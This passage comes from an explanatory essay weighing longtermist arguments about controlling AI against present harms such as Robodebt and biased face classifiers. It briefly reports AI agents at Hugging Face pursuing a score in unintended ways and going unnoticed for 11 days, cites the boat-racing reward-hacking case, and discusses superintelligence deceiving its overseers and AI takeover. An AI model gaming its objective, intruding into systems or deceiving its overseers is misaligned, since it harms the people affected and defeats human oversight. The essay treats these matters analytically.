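Sceptics dispute different parts of this formula. If Aguirre is right that nobody could hold on to a superintelligence, *p* is close to zero. If Hanson is right that values will keep drifting, *q* is close to zero. And if people would converge on similar values after enough reflection, V<sub>1</sub> and V<sub>2</sub> are nearly equal. In any of these cases, it matters little in the long run who is in control. The long-run proposition is that lasting effects depend mainly on whether anyone can control AI. For it to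 hold, at least one of these cases must be true, or the harm from uncontrolled AI must be so great that the differences between human controllers are small by comparison.

It may matter who holds control, because human controllers could differ greatly. MacAskill argues that the people most likely to become world dictators are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and that they might torture their enemies for entertainment. A future under such a ruler could be worse than one that no human controlled. In that case, better methods of controlling AI would do harm if that ruler got them first, so their long-run value depends on who uses them.

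Timing is another reason to doubt the 2014 sentence, which treats who controls AI as a short-term question. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that some agreements to share power will be feasible only if people begin work on them before an intelligence explosion. They want several democratic countries to host the data centres and chip factories that advanced AI depends on, and many parties to keep access to the best models. A country has a reason to accept such terms while it doesn't know whether it will lead, but it has much less to gain from them once it is 150 times as large as its nearest rival.

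## Does the size of the future justify putting the long run first?

If lock-in is possible, most of the people whom decisions about AI will affect do not exist yet. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should be a main concern in deciding what to do now, and strong longtermism makes them the first concern. Applied to AI, the argument has four premises:

- Future people count as much as people alive today.
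- There could be very many of them.
- Some things we can do now would predictably change their prospects.
- Influencing whether people can control advanced AI, and who controls it, is one of those things.

The first premise is moral and the others are factual. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley, 2021) defends the first, stating that "the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens". The argument also needs a rule for choosing under uncertainty, since nobody knows how many future people there will be or whether a given action will help them. Most longtermists use expected value, as in the off-switch game, weighting each possible result by its probability.

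### How many future people there could be

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) supposed that an average star could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, which makes 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. If each lived for about a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If computers could run conscious minds, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives a second.

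Bostrom concluded that this argument favours reducing existential risk over developing technology as fast as possible, although it may seem to favour speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose almost none of what they offer, whereas an existential catastrophe would lose all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he calculated that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

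*The case for strong longtermism* (2021), by the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, uses much smaller numbers. Their lowest estimate of the expected number of future lives is 10<sup>14</sup>, equivalent to 10 billion people per century on Earth for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species. Their main estimate is 10<sup>24</sup> because they give some weight to space settlement and conscious computers.

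Large possible populations dominate the expected number of future people, even when they are unlikely. A 50% chance of no future people at all only halves the estimate, but a 1% chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years raises the lowest estimate a hundredfold.

### What $100 could buy

Greaves and MacAskill compare the far future with the present by asking how much good $100 can do. They define the far future as everything more than about 100 years from now. Their benchmark for the near future is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100.

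For AI they have no such data and reason from guesses that they consider cautious. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would prevent 1% of these catastrophes. The spending then lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points. As $100 is one ten-millionth of $1 billion, it lowers the risk by 10<sup>−12</sup>, and on the main estimate:

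10<sup>−12</sup> × 10<sup>24</sup> lives = 10<sup>12</sup> lives, or one trillion

The table gives their results for other uses of the money. The bednet figure counts only lives saved in the near future.

| Use of $100 | Lives saved if 10<sup>14</sup> are to come | If 10<sup>18</sup> | If 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
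| Preparing for pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

AI safety is the only row that beats bednets in every column. Even on the lowest estimate it is 4,000 times as good, so this part of the case does not depend on space settlement or conscious computers. But it also has the least evidence behind it. Astronomers can count asteroids, but nobody has observed how much an extra billion dollars reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe.

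The figures also apply to an additional dollar spent in 2021, when the only major foundation with a focus on AI risk was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

### Thorstad's model

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, accepts expected value reasoning and agrees that future people count equally. But in *High risk, low reward* he argues that reducing existential risk may be worth much less than longtermists think, particularly if the risk is as high as many of them believe. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

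Suppose every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. If we survive this century, we get its value and a chance at each later one:

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>*v* + … = *v* ÷ *r*

At a risk of 20% per century, survival is worth only five centuries of human life, because something will probably kill us before long. Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave later risks as they are. Our chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, so the gain is:

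*f* × *r* × (*v* ÷ *r*) = *f* × *v*

The starting level of risk cancels out of the calculation. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as a tenth of a century, whether that risk was 20% or 2%. Even eliminating it would be worth only one century, no matter how many stars humanity could settle.

The result changes if only the present century is dangerous. If risk falls to a low level *q* after that, survival is worth *v* ÷ *q*, and the gain is:

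*f* × *r* × *v* ÷ *q*

With *f* = 0.1, *r* = 0.2 and *q* = 0.001, the gain is 0.1 × 0.2 × *v* ÷ 0.001 = 20*v*. This is 200 times the 0.1*v* that the same effort gains when risk stays constant. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, called such a dangerous stage the "time of perils". It has to be short, as the gains from a 10% cut in this century's risk show:

| Centuries at 20% risk | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
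|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2*v* | 20*v* | 200*v* |
| 2 | 1.6*v* | 16*v* | 160*v* |
| 10 | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 26.9*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and, if they survive, can expect a long and happy life, so precautions are well worth taking. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die even with precautions, so they would do better to enjoy the time they have.

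Thorstad also considers worlds in which later centuries are better than this one. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5*v* when the risk is 20% per century. That is more than 0.1*v* but still modest, and reducing risk is still worth less when the risk is higher.

Thorstad's model removes the trillions from the table of what $100 can buy, but it does not put bednets ahead. If a century holds 10 billion lives and $1 billion cut total risk by 1%, the gain would be 0.01 × 10 billion = 100 million lives, or 10 lives per $100, which is 400 times the figure for bednets. If AI accounted for only half of all existential risk, the same spending would save 5 lives per $100. The result for AI therefore depends heavily on the guess about how much $1 billion would reduce risk. Thorstad allows that some efforts may be cheap enough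 to justify by their benefits to people alive today.

### Would controlled superintelligence end the danger?

People who expect a short time of perils need a reason to think that risk will fall by a factor of hundreds and stay low. Thorstad examines three such reasons and finds each too weak.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that familiar improvements fall well short of what the argument needs. If all nations united, for instance, a government that now protects 5% of the world's people would protect 20 times as many, and so might care only 20 times as much about their survival.

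Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that rich societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. His model treats consumption as the source of danger, but Thorstad objects that the main risks come from technology. Thorstad adds that even safety technology can be dangerous, since a device that can deflect an asteroid away from Earth could also send one towards it. Countries also tend to leave global safety to one another.

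The remaining hope is that people will settle other planets. Thorstad agrees that this would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but those risks are a tiny part of Ord's total. He doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

Controlled superintelligence is a more promising candidate. Bostrom suggested that AI might put civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential risks. Such an entity could look for engineered viruses everywhere, stop wars and prevent anyone from building a second, uncontrolled superintelligence. The danger from AI might also come mostly from one transition. If the first very capable systems reliably protected people, they could help keep later systems under control, and the risk need not recur every century.

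Thorstad sets this argument aside as too large for his paper. In a forum version of the paper, Thorstad (2022) says only that the arguments that do *not* appeal to AI are too weak. But one of his general reasons for doubt applies here too. Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and superintelligence would presumably produce much more technology. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence will confer and how easily people could then create dangerous technologies, whether or not the machine escapes control. If he is right, a world with many obedient superintelligences could be at least as dangerous as the present one.

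A single entity would avoid that problem because it would have no rivals, but its unchallenged power would also make permanent tyranny possible. Gaining safety this way could therefore make each later century less valuable. If life under the entity were worth a tenth as much as otherwise, the gain of 20*v* in the example would shrink to about 2*v*.

One reason a longtermist might not put survival first is that improving the futures in which we survive could add more value. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that we have an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, but that the future we then get will be only 10% as good as the best feasible one. Making survival certain would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Making the surviving futures as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, which is 36 times as much. Because improving the future may be harder than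 protecting it, he places the two only "in the same ballpark" of priority. He recommends, among other projects, preventing a small group from taking power. On his numbers, who controls AI deserves at least as much of a longtermist's attention as whether anyone can control it.

Other critics reply to Thorstad that we don't have to be confident that risk will fall. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth:

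0.1 × 20*v* + 0.9 × 0.1*v* = 2.09*v*

This is about 21 times its value in a world of constant risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to human survival for a billion years. I find this reply strong against anyone who uses the constant-risk model as a forecast. But the lower a possible level of risk, the more of the sum comes from that possibility. A 1% chance that risk falls to one in a million per century would add 200*v*, a hundred times the total from the more moderate calculation. People who distrust conclusions that depend on remote possibilities will therefore distrust this one.

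### Cluelessness

Greaves and MacAskill imagine people in the Middle Ages who wanted to help the far future. They might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and overlooked the enormous value of science. We could be making mistakes that will look just as bad to our descendants.

This kind of ignorance does no harm in many everyday decisions. A shopping trip can change which people meet and have children, and therefore who is alive in a thousand years. But since we have no idea whether the change will be good or bad, the possibilities cancel out when we compare one trip with another. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety work is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it is just as likely to backfire as to succeed. They also recommend reserving some probability for everything we haven't thought of.

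AI is a harder case than they acknowledge, because informed people disagree about whether alignment work helps or harms. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung found that the techniques that align a system with everyone may also let a few people realign it with themselves. Nielsen argues that much alignment work speeds up progress towards catastrophic capabilities.

Because the stakes are so high, the argument can survive evidence that a project is much less effective than its supporters think, but a small shift in the odds between help and harm can reverse its conclusion. Suppose spending on AI safety has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected benefit is then 2% of what it would be if it were sure to help. On the lowest population estimate, $100 would still save an expected 2 lives, which is 80 times as good as bednets. If the percentages are reversed, the same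 $100 leads to an expected loss of 2 lives.

Another objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. Greaves and MacAskill work out what a sceptic would have to believe to rate AI safety below bednets. One combination is 10<sup>14</sup> future lives, a 0.001% risk of AI catastrophe, and a billion dollars of spending that removes 0.001% of that risk, which comes to 0.001 lives per $100. They call this combination unreasonable but concede that the issue is contentious. Someone who thinks AI is a tool like any other might accept all three estimates.

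If people don't know what would help, they could pay for research or save the money until they do. Greaves and MacAskill suggest a national fund for the far future, and note that some charitable institutions have lasted for centuries, including an English school that dates from 597. Saving makes sense for dangers that arrive slowly, but would help little against an AI catastrophe that arrived before anyone spent the money.

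### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10<sup>18</sup>). The gamble has an expected value of a million lives, so a theory that maximizes expected value tells you to take it, even though you will almost certainly save nobody. Many people think a theory that requires this must be wrong, and philosophers call the requirement fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill regard it as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail.

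Their main defence is that the alternatives may be worse. Exchanging the certainty of saving 1,000 people for a 99 per cent chance of saving 10,000 seems good. So does each further exchange that lowers the probability by one per cent of its current value and multiplies the number of people by ten. After about 2,750 such exchanges, the probability is down to one in a trillion. Anyone who rejects that gamble must at some point refuse a slight loss of probability, however large the gain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that theories requiring such a refusal have strange consequences, including extreme caution in some ordinary cases.

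Another defence is that the relevant probabilities aren't that small. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that a government that spent $1 billion on AI safety would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. People wear helmets and seat belts against smaller risks. Cycling 35 miles, for example, carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. The case is much weaker for a donor who gives $10,000, because their chance of preventing a catastrophe is only 1 in 10 billion. Greaves and MacAskill accept that the objection may succeed against individuals even if it fails against societies.

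The defence works well for the probability of making a difference. But the main population estimate also includes small probabilities of space settlement and conscious computers, which raise the benefit from 100 lives to a trillion. Someone who wants to avoid fanaticism can use the first column of the table.

### Discounting

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it comes. Some of their reasons are uncontroversial, such as that later generations may be richer, so an extra dollar would do less for them. Greaves and MacAskill object only to pure time preference, which gives well-being itself less weight because it comes later.

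Even a small discount rate would defeat the argument from the size of the future. At 1% a year, a life in 500 years counts for about 1/150 of a life today. If the population stays constant forever, the whole future adds up to only about 100 years' worth of present lives (1 ÷ 0.01), and a million extra years add almost nothing.

Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference, since the date of someone's suffering seems no more relevant than the place. Economists are more divided. In one survey of specialists in discounting, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero. A person might also care more about their contemporaries, much as they care more about their family. That position is more attractive, but it would be hard to justify giving living people a trillion times as much weight as anyone else.

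Thorstad gives opponents of longtermism a way to discount future benefits without time preference. A benefit in 500 years is worth less if humanity may not survive to enjoy it. At a constant risk of 20% per century, the chance of surviving five centuries is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. This discount is much smaller than 1% a year, but it still keeps the expected future short. Unlike time preference, it disappears if the world becomes safe.

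### People who might never exist

On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity died out, the people who would have lived later would never exist, so extinction would not be worse for them. It would still be terrible for the people it killed, but it would not be as bad as losing 10<sup>14</sup> lives, and most of the expected value in the table would disappear.

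Greaves and MacAskill answer that AI differs from asteroids in this respect. If a dictator or an AI system took lasting control, a vast population might still exist, and its members' lives would go well or badly depending on who or what was in charge. It is good to improve the lives of people who will exist anyway.

This answer helps only with catastrophes that leave someone to benefit. An AI takeover that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with machines that feel nothing would be equivalent to extinction for this purpose. The answer works best for a human regime that uses controlled AI to entrench itself. A longtermist who holds a person-affecting view would therefore focus less on whether people can control AI and more on who controls it.

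One complication is that different policies lead to different people being born. Those who grew up under the dictator would not have existed under a democracy, so the dictatorship is arguably not worse for *them*. Greaves and MacAskill think this argument proves too much. Climate policy also changes who will be born, and almost nobody concludes that how hot the planet gets can't matter to future generations.

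### What the stakes permit

Even if it would be best to put the far future first, people might have no duty to do so. Greaves and MacAskill reply that duties grow with the stakes. In wartime, for example, people may have to give up luxuries and accept danger. They argue that when the stakes are very high and the sacrifice is fairly small, we ought to choose one of the best options. They do not claim to know how much sacrifice morality can require, but they doubt that rich societies are anywhere near the limit.

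The same reasoning could be dangerous if used by someone who expected to control superintelligence. A politician or chief executive might decide that seizing power was justified because trillions of people would benefit. Greaves and MacAskill reject this. They think that constraints against serious wrongs are absolute or nearly so, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term good. They say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror. This is a reasonable moral position, but the constraints come from outside the expected-value calculation, which by itself sets no limit on what anyone may do for the sake of 10<sup>24</sup> people.

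### The interests of people alive now

Some of the case for controlling AI doesn't depend on future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety and pollution, would justify spending far more on preventing AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war. They also think it is a better guide for democracies than strong longtermism, because strong longtermism could require extreme sacrifices from voters, while cost-benefit analysis limits spending to what citizens would be willing to pay for their own safety.

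A rough calculation with Greaves and MacAskill's cautious guess shows how this works. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, and that $1 billion lowers its probability by 0.001 percentage points. The United States has about 340 million people, so the spending would save 3,400 American lives in expectation. US agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million. The benefit is therefore:

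3,400 × $10 million = $34 billion

This benefit is 34 times the cost, even without counting foreigners or people not yet born. But it depends on a guess about how effective the money would be. If the money were a hundred times less effective, it would save 34 lives, worth $340 million. That is less than the cost, so the government should not spend it.

For a donor who wants to help only people alive today, anywhere in the world, whether AI safety beats bednets depends on how large the risk is. With 8 billion people at risk, the same guess implies that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, about a third as many as bednets. But the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite was a 5% chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, if $1 billion still prevents 1% of the catastrophes, $100 saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bednets.

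It also depends on how soon transformative AI arrives, since most of today's adults would have died before a catastrophe in 2100. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed a date of October 2032 for the first general AI system. An expert panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in April and May 2026 gave a median of 2050, using a demanding definition of AGI and assuming it arrives before 2100. Either date falls within the expected lifetime of most people alive today. On these forecasts, loss of control is a long-run danger because of how long its effects would last, but it may begin soon enough to kill people who are now middle-aged.

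Delay could also harm people alive today. Bostrom pointed out that advanced technology might cure diseases or stop ageing, but too late for people who die before it arrives. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths as soon as it existed, which is an extreme assumption, then a year's delay would be worthwhile for people now alive only if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points.

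On this assumption, living people should accept a delay of about 16 months to reduce risk by one percentage point. Bostrom's calculation for total well-being justified a delay of more than 10 million years. If the technology would prevent only a tenth of deaths, living people should accept about 13 years for the same reduction. They therefore benefit from slowing down while each year of delay removes a substantial amount of risk, and from speeding up once it no longer does. How much risk a year removes depends partly on whether researchers use it to find better methods of control, and nobody has a reliable estimate.

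## Do present harms have a prior claim on attention?

Automated decisions have already harmed some of the living people whom these calculations count as possible victims of a future catastrophe. From 2016, an Australian government scheme later known as Robodebt used software to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. The software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those in which they had correctly claimed benefits. The government then demanded money back. In 2021 a federal judge found that it had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people.

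This was simple arithmetic, not modern AI. The software did what officials intended, so nobody had lost control of it. People who prioritize the near term are mostly concerned with harms like this one. The harm is certain, and it falls on people we can identify, many of them poor or otherwise disadvantaged. Someone could also fix it now.

### The argument from justice

In *Gender Shades* (2018), the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the audit after the results became public, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

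Nobody can measure progress on preventing a loss of control over superintelligence in this way, because there is no superintelligence to test. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, has said he doesn't worry about advanced AI for "the same reason I don't worry about overpopulation on Mars". Prunkl and Whittlestone quote him as an example of someone who prefers to work on problems people already understand.

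In *Big bang, low bar*, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that uncertainty is a poor reason to set a danger aside. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per launch, while its engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price treats that rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could kill everyone.

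Price's rule helps us decide which dangers to watch, but not how to divide a budget between a possible catastrophe and a harm that is already happening. The expected-value argument is meant to help with that second decision.

Being able to identify the victims also matters less than it first appears. Suppose an official can either free one wrongly imprisoned person or change a procedure that would wrongly imprison two people next year. It is hard to see why those two should count for less just because nobody knows their names yet.

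A better reason for giving present victims priority is that somebody has wronged them. The Australian government owed the people in the Robodebt case their money back, even if it could have done more good by spending the money on something else. But victims have this claim only against whoever wronged them, which does not include a researcher who studies off switches. Companies and governments therefore have a strong duty to repair the damage they do, but the argument from justice does not show that present harms should come first for everybody.

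### Who answers for the machine

Gebru left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a research paper and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile P. Torres examine why companies want to build AGI. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of overlapping ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies are rooted in the twentieth-century eugenics movement and that many of its discriminatory attitudes survive among people who want to build AGI. They also argue that the systems these people build harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders evade accountability.

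Talk of sentient machines can also hide the people whose work goes into building them. TIME's profile of Gebru describes her institute's research on poorly paid data workers, many of them in the Global South. She says imagining a sentient machine with no humans involved is part of "a concerted effort to hide what's going on".

The history of an idea can't determine whether it is true, and the worry about control is much older than the movement Gebru and Torres describe, since Butler and Turing both expressed it. But Gebru and Torres mainly criticize the goal of building AGI. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which engineers can develop safety protocols. Aguirre also wants people to build limited tools, but he argues from the fear that superintelligence would be uncontrollable, while Gebru and Torres argue largely from injustice.

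Gebru's point about language also applies to the Hugging Face intrusion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, warns that institutions may overstate the independence of AI systems and obscure the human decisions behind them. A headline about rogue agents leaves out that OpenAI switched off safeguards, gave the agents impossible tasks and dismissed an alert.

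None of this requires people to stop discussing loss of control, because a company can be responsible for a machine it fails to control. English law offers a parallel in *Rylands v Fletcher*, a case from the 1860s in which water escaped from a mill owner's reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. The courts made the mill owner pay for the damage, although he had not been careless himself. A company that has warned the public about a danger will also find it harder to claim later that the danger was unforeseeable.

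A court can order a company to pay for a data breach or a discriminatory hiring tool, but after human extinction nobody would be left to sue or compensate. Holding companies responsible for the worst outcomes therefore means imposing duties on them beforehand, such as submitting to inspections and halting a project when ordered to.

### Mueller's case against planning for AGI

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, rejects the long-run worry altogether. He published his argument in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025, and Georgia Tech summarises it in *All-Powerful AI Isn't an Existential Threat* (2026). He says that nobody agrees on what AGI is and that AI always pursues a goal people have given it. When a system seems to ignore its instructions, he argues, the instructions are inconsistent. One program in a boat-racing game, for example, kept circling the course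 because that earned more points than winning. Mueller compares this to companies that obey the letter of a regulation while defeating its purpose, and says programmers can correct the machine. He adds that AI would need robots, a power supply and some way to maintain itself to escape human control for good.

He concludes that governments should regulate AI by sector, using copyright law to deal with companies that copy text to train models and medical regulators to oversee AI in medicine. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which introduces an earlier version of his argument, adds that belief in AGI diverts resources from immediate risks and could centralise control over the digital economy.

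The boat program resembles what happened at Hugging Face, where agents also pursued a score in a way nobody intended. But Mueller's remedy depends on people noticing the fault in time. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expressed a similar view in 2016 when he asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) replies to him that a superintelligence could deceive and manipulate the people watching it. In 2026, OpenAI took 11 days to notice what its agents were doing, even though they were not superintelligent.

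Regulation by sector makes sense for a tool with one use. A medical regulator, for example, knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like. Sector regulation is less suitable for an AI agent that can both research health spending and break into a government portal, because no single sector's regulator would be responsible for the agent itself.

Another argument for concentrating on the present is that AI can endanger humanity only through human failings such as carelessness, greed or bad regulation. We have reason to correct these anyway, so we might not need to study superintelligence separately. Swoboda and colleagues reply that we may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings matter most. An engineer trying to prevent another Challenger disaster would need to know how cold affects a rocket's seals, as well as about arrogant managers.

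### Do long-run fears crowd out present ones?

A person could accept that both kinds of harm matter and still make the empirical claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms such as Robodebt. A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* called on people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

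Swoboda and colleagues break down the argument that talk of existential risk reduces action on present harms. Such talk supposedly does this by increasing hype and investment, letting technology executives dominate policy debates, helping companies turn discussion towards the future, and leading politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have also long been influential in other industries, where they usually play down the dangers of their products.

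Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction claim largely unsupported, though they accept some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against uncontrolled superintelligence, so they are not neutral.

"Crowding out" can mean that present harms get a smaller share of attention or that they get less attention in total. Suppose a legislature spends 10 hours a year on AI, 8 of them on present harms. After a wave of alarm about extinction, it spends 30 hours, 12 of them on present harms. The share for present harms falls from 80% to 40%, but the time spent on them rises by 50%. If the legislature had only 10 hours a year for AI, the same fall in share would halve the time spent on present harms to 4 hours. Evidence of a falling share is therefore not enough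 to show that present harms get less attention in total.

#### The survey experiments

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether headlines about existential risk from AI make people care less about its present harms (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants saw either no headlines or five headlines with short introductions, all about existential risks, immediate harms, or AI's benefits. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone.

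Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table gives the effect of seeing the existential headlines, in points on the rating scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
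| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Immediate harm is likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harm would have a large impact (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, the usual 5% threshold would still produce three or four apparent discoveries by chance.

The strongest evidence for the distraction claim is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (*p* = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

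These results are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry. But participants rated each danger separately, so they could express concern about one without giving up concern about another. A legislator with one free afternoon or a foundation with one grant has to choose. The experiments also measured how a few headlines affected people who had just read them, whereas critics worry about years of press coverage and lobbying.

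In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems, which is a more cautious claim than the article's title. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, is less careful, concluding from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Talking about present harms may even be necessary for action on long-run ones. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and communications organisations, argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't easily picture how such a catastrophe would affect them. They found that concern rises when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, someone who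 wants public support for controls on superintelligence would do well to begin with the harms people already recognise.

#### Laws, budgets and institutions

The *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* review notes that the experiments do not settle how fears about the future affect funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

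California's laws give little support to the claim that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms, since legislators there evidently had time for both. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In 2025 he signed a narrower bill on catastrophic risks and, two weeks later, one regulating companion chatbots.

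President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses as well as the dangers of very powerful models. President Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office in January 2025. In this case, opposition to regulation displaced attention to both present harms and catastrophic risks.

The British government provides better evidence for the critics. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would focus on the most serious risks, not on bias or freedom of speech. A public body with scarce technical staff thus excluded one kind of present harm from its work. However, British regulators still deal with discrimination, and the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, including the use of AI to make images of child abuse. The government ranked harms by how serious it thought they were,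 and it prioritised some present harms.

The evidence about funding is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 article by Grunewald, which found that organisations working on AI ethics were still receiving funds. That doesn't show how much they would have received if donors had been less interested in extinction. It is therefore doubtful that concern about extinction distracts the public from present harms, but it may still distract particular agencies and funders.

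### Proposals for reconciliation

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in a 2018 paper. He proposed dividing researchers instead into those who build AI for its intellectual interest and those who want it to benefit society. He argued that people in the second group could work together on social norms, technical methods and policies that improve AI of every kind. The proposal is attractive, but it doesn't settle what they should do when they have money for only one project.

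Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, gave a more practical reason for cooperation in 2019. They pointed out that decisions made now may heavily constrain later choices. For example, if police forces buy systems that nobody can inspect, it may be harder to demand inspection once the systems are much more powerful. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen likewise describe AI as a risk factor, and offer this account as a "bridge" between research on present harms and existential risk.

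Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrow from constitutional law the concept of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such an agreement is appropriate when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon. Stix and Maas cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an achievement that such agreements made possible. Governments with very different religions and political theories could all condemn torture without first agreeing on why it is wrong. The idea resembles the philosopher John Rawls's overlapping consensus, in which people with different moral doctrines support the same principles of justice.

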